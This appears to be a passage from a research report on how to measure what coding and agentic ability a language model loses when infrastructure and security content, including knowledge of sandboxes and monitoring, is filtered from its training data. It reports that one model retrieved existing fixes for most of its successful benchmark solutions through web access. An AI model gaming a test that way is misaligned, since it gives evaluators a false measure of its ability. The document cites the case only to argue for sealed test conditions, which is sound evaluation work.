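Loss on transcripts of solved tasks comes closer to agentic work. A transcript records each command an agent issued and each output it received, and even a small model can try to predict the next token. The best evidence for this measure comes from *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025), the report on Meta's Code World Model. In one experiment, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens, then trained versions of it on different mixtures for another trillion tokens. They fine-tuned each version and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

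| Material added in the last trillion tokens | Loss on reference fixes | Loss on agent transcripts | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three below | 0.64 | 0.39 | 14.6% |
| GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes) | 0.55 | 0.37 | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and records of running Python programs | 0.54 | 0.38 | 18.4% |
| Both of these and agent transcripts from containers | 0.54 | 0.29 | 22.1% |

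The SWE-bench score rose twice, and each time a different loss fell sharply. Pull requests mainly helped the model predict the finished fix, while container transcripts helped it predict the steps leading to it. Tracking only one loss would have missed one of the improvements, so the filtering experiment should record both. The transcripts should come from several agents, because a model can predict one agent's transcripts well just by resembling that agent.

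Short coding tests are the third substitute, if the developer scores them by likelihood. A pass rate gives no credit to a model that nearly produces the right program. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared pass rates with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, divided by the answer's length. The paper's signal-to-noise ratio is the spread of scores among models divided by the random fluctuation in one model's score near the end of training. For 1-billion-parameter models on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the ratio was 2.0 with pass rates and 41.8 with bits per byte. On HumanEval, it rose from 6.1 to 25.1.

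Infrastructure questions could use the same scoring. An examiner might describe a service and ask for the line that makes it run as a non-root user. Many such questions have more than one right answer, but a likelihood score favors the wording the examiner chose, so each question should list several accepted answers.

### Predicting larger models from small ones

Results from small models predict fairly well which of two corpora will produce the better large model. Magnusson and colleagues ranked their 25 corpora using models with 150 million parameters, and the ranking correctly predicted the better corpus at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs. On HumanEval and MBPP, the small models' pass rates were almost useless for predicting the better corpus, but likelihood scores raised the accuracy to about 80%. Heineman and colleagues report about 95% accuracy on the same two tests with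 bits per byte, apparently because they also used that measure for the larger models.

Most people would expect a model trained without Dockerfiles to write worse ones, but it is harder to predict how much worse a large model would be. In the GRAM experiment, the gap on missing subjects grew with model size, so a single pair of small models would probably understate the loss in infrastructure skill at larger sizes. The developer needs pairs at several sizes to see how the gap changes.

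Extending that trend to much larger models adds more error. Heineman and colleagues used models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's bits per byte, and were off by 1.0% on MBPP and 7.9% on HumanEval. An 8% error could hide a 2% effect, although the errors for two matched models might partly cancel. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves across model sizes, and none chose corpora more efficiently than a simple ranking at one size. Small runs can compare filter widths and show a trend, but estimating the effect in SWE-bench points requires models large enough to be evaluated on that benchmark.

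Heineman and colleagues also offer a way to reduce noise with little extra computation. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and averaging the scores of the last few made rankings slightly more reliable. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated widely between checkpoints also tended to vary more between separate training runs. Developers can therefore use checkpoints to choose stable benchmarks before doing repeat runs, but they cannot tell from checkpoints whether a particular run was lucky.

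### What agent training may teach back

Post-training could undo much of the filter's effect, because developers train coding agents in the kind of environment that the broad filter tries to keep out of the corpus. The *CWM* project, for example, collected 3 million transcripts of agents running commands, editing files and reading error messages in Docker containers. It trained the model to predict the agents' actions and half of the environment's outputs.

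These transcripts and related material made up 30% of a 5-trillion-token training stage, or 1.5 trillion tokens. By the earlier estimate, the whole of The Stack v3 contains about 44 billion tokens of Dockerfiles, shell scripts and PowerShell. Much of the 1.5 trillion consists of records of Python programs and has little to do with infrastructure, but a developer who filtered the first stage of training and then added data on this scale could still easily put back more command-line data than the filter removed.

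The recovery would probably be uneven. The containers in the *CWM* project already had the right software installed, so the agents practised running tests and reading errors but seldom had to build an environment from scratch. A filtered model might relearn how to interpret a failed test and still be unable to write a Kubernetes manifest. The transcripts also came from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which were presumably trained on infrastructure content, so a model trained on the transcripts could pick up some of that knowledge.

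The experiment should therefore test every model both before and after agent training. The agentic benchmarks are of little use before it. A version of the CWM model fine-tuned without agent transcripts in the required format solved almost no SWE-bench tasks because it made formatting errors. Filtered and unfiltered models would both score near zero, so their scores wouldn't measure the effect of removing infrastructure content. For the test before agent training, the developer could rely on the substitutes, or first teach every model the command format with simple exercises that involve no infrastructure, such as editing text files.

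Giving every model the same post-training is easy when they all imitate the same transcripts. In reinforcement learning, however, each model learns from its own attempts. In each of three rounds, the CWM developers had their model practise, kept its best transcripts, and retrained an earlier version on them. The retrained model scored 30% on SWE-bench Verified after the first round, 37% after the second, and 43% after the third. A filtered model that began with fewer successes would have fewer good transcripts to learn from, so a small early gap between it and an unfiltered model could grow. That growth would be a real loss caused by filtering, and the developer should make it visible by reporting results after imitation and after reinforcement learning separately. Every model should also practise on the same fixed list of tasks, whereas the CWM developers adjusted their list according to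 how often their model succeeded.

After agent training, each model should take the tests twice, once with access to documentation and once without.

| Result for the broad-filter model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Behind before agent training, level afterwards | Agent training restored the skill |
| Behind after agent training, but level when it has manuals | It lacks facts that it can look up |
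| Behind after agent training even with manuals | It lacks skill that manuals do not supply |

The documentation should be an offline copy of the relevant manuals, since agents with live web access can find the answers. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, examined runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro and found that the model had retrieved the existing fix for 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor sealed the projects' change history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Those drops are several times larger than the loss from filtering that the experiment is meant to detect.

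The developer must also repeat the security and infrastructure knowledge tests after agent training. If engineering skill has returned, some of the unwanted knowledge has probably returned too. This matters most for a developer who wants to keep knowledge of sandboxes out of the model, because agent training runs the model inside a sandbox. Roland and colleagues list the effect of post-training on filtered models as an open question.

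### How small a difference the benchmarks can detect

When two models attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree reveal a difference between them. If they disagree on a share *d* of *n* tasks, the standard error of the difference in their scores is approximately:

standard error = √(*d* ÷ *n*)

With 10% disagreement, the standard error is 1.4 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 3.4 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. A real difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% significance level. The smallest detectable losses are therefore about 4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

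On 89 tasks, 10% disagreement means about nine tasks. The difference would be significant under a standard sign test only if at least eight of those nine favored the same model.

The 10% figure is probably optimistic for the models in such an experiment. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses and at two randomness settings, ten times each, for 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation of a model's score between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. That median implies that two runs of the same model disagree on about 22% of tasks (2 × 500 × 0.015²), while 10% disagreement corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.0 point.

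| Tasks | Disagreement | Standard error | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 1.4 points | 4 points |
| 500 | 22% | 2.1 points | 6 points |
| 89 | 10% | 3.4 points | 9 points |
| 89 | 22% | 5.0 points | 14 points |

Bjarnason and colleagues made the model always choose its most probable next token, but scores still varied at least as much as before, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change a word. Two attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the transcript. In one case, a model failed when it searched a single file for a piece of code and succeeded when it happened to search the whole folder.

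Repeating the benchmark makes it possible to detect smaller differences between models. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of variation, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per model and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. But extra runs on the same 500 tasks cannot show whether the difference would hold on a different set of tasks, which a company would want to know before deciding whether to filter.

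Nor can they remove variation between training runs. Two models trained on the same corpus with different random starts will score differently, and on most of the multiple-choice tests in *DataDecide* the standard deviation reached 2 points for some corpora. It may be larger or smaller on agentic tests. If it is also 2 points there, a single pair of models compared on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 3.2 points, even with only 10% disagreement:

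√(1.4² + 2² + 2²) ≈ 3.2

The smallest detectable loss is then about 9 points instead of 4. Training three models on each corpus would reduce it to about 6.

Choosing tests on which the filter should do the most harm is a cheaper way to improve the odds of detecting an effect. Suppose the broad filter lowers success by 15 points on system administration and security tasks and has no effect elsewhere. If those tasks make up a fifth of a benchmark, the total score falls by only 3 points, which is too little to detect reliably with either 89 or 500 tasks. But a 15-point fall is detectable on the roughly 100 such tasks in Terminal-Bench Pro. The smallest detectable fall there is about 9 points if the two models' results differ on 10% of tasks and 13 points if they differ on 22%, before allowing for variation between training runs. SWE-bench Verified is still useful for checking that ordinary bug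 fixing has not suffered.

### Keeping the test conditions equal

The memory and processing power available during an agentic benchmark can change its score by more than filtering the training data might. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six limits on these resources. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than when each task was strictly held to its recommended resources. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points.

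Under strict resource limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors, often when a brief jump in memory use made the system stop the container. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut this to 2.1% without significantly changing the score. Beyond that point, the extra memory let the agent succeed with heavier methods, such as installing large libraries. Three times the recommendation is therefore a sensible ceiling for the filtering experiment.

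If every model runs under the same limits, much of this effect cancels out of the comparison, but some may remain because the filter could change how an agent uses its machine. In one Terminal-Bench task, some models install many data-science packages and run out of memory before they write any code, while others write the calculation themselves. A model with less infrastructure knowledge might use the memory-heavy method more often, or fail to diagnose why its container stopped. Running the final comparison under both tight and generous limits would reveal such an effect.

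Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, but did not measure this formally. The developer should therefore alternate between models throughout the test period instead of testing one model one week and another the next. Anthropic advises being sceptical of gaps below 3 points between models unless the test setups are documented and matched.

The main comparison should use one harness for all models, because scores depend on the harness. The full *CWM* model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 53.9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with its own harness and between 36.0% and 42.6% with two others. With only the basic command line and no special editing tools, it scored 42.1%. A filtered model might lose even more under that restriction, because it would have to do everything through shell commands. A second comparison limited to the command line would also be useful.

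The developer should also decide on the list of tasks in advance. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. The missing 23 are 4.6% of the benchmark, more than the smallest difference it can detect in the best case. If the tasks that are hardest to run also need the most infrastructure knowledge, leaving them out would hide part of the cost. For the same reason, the developer should decide before testing whether to count a stopped container as a failure or allow another attempt. It should also remove faulty tasks, such as those OpenAI found in the original SWE-Bench Pro, before testing any model.

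### Reporting the cost

The main result should be a score, with its margin of error, for each category of task, such as application code, setup, deployment, log reading and secure configuration. A single average would hide how the effect differs between categories. Before the experiment, the developer should name one or two categories as the main test. With eight independent categories and no real effect in any of them, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference at the 5% level is about 34%. For configuration tasks, the developer should also report how many working answers were insecure.

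A developer who finds no significant difference should also report the largest loss consistent with the data. If a filtered model scores 1 point lower and the standard error is 1.4 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 4. Reporting only that the difference was not significant would give readers too favourable an impression of the filtered model.

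Extra compute is a second useful unit because it has a price. If a filtered model has a compute ratio of 0.95 on application code and improves at the same rate as the unfiltered model, it needs about 5% more training to catch up (1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.05), or roughly 12,000 chip-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model described above. Equal rates are doubtful for infrastructure, because a model may improve very slowly at a subject missing from its corpus. The developer should test this by training the filtered model longer, and should report if it never catches up.

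Developers who are choosing a filter also need to know what they get for the cost. Chen and colleagues measured the knowledge that remained after filtering as a share of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing:

knowledge remaining = (filtered score − chance) ÷ (unfiltered score − chance)

Dividing the engineering loss by the share of knowledge removed then gives the loss for each tenth of the knowledge removed. As an invented example, suppose an unfiltered model scores 40% on a four-option security test, where guessing scores 25%. The middle filter lowers the security score to 31%, removing 60% of the model's advantage over guessing, and lowers the engineering score by 3 points, or 0.5 points per tenth. The broad filter lowers the security score to 29.5%, removing 70% of the advantage, and lowers the engineering score by 9 points, or about 1.3 points per tenth.

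The average for the broad filter makes it look better than it is. Compared with the middle filter, it removes only another tenth of the security knowledge but lowers engineering performance by another 6 points. The developer should therefore plot engineering loss against knowledge removed for every filter width and several classifier thresholds, as Chen and colleagues did for weapons knowledge, to show where the loss begins to climb. A developer who wants to keep the model from learning about its own sandbox needs a separate plot, using questions about containers and monitoring instead of the security test, because the broad filter may remove much more of that knowledge than the middle one.
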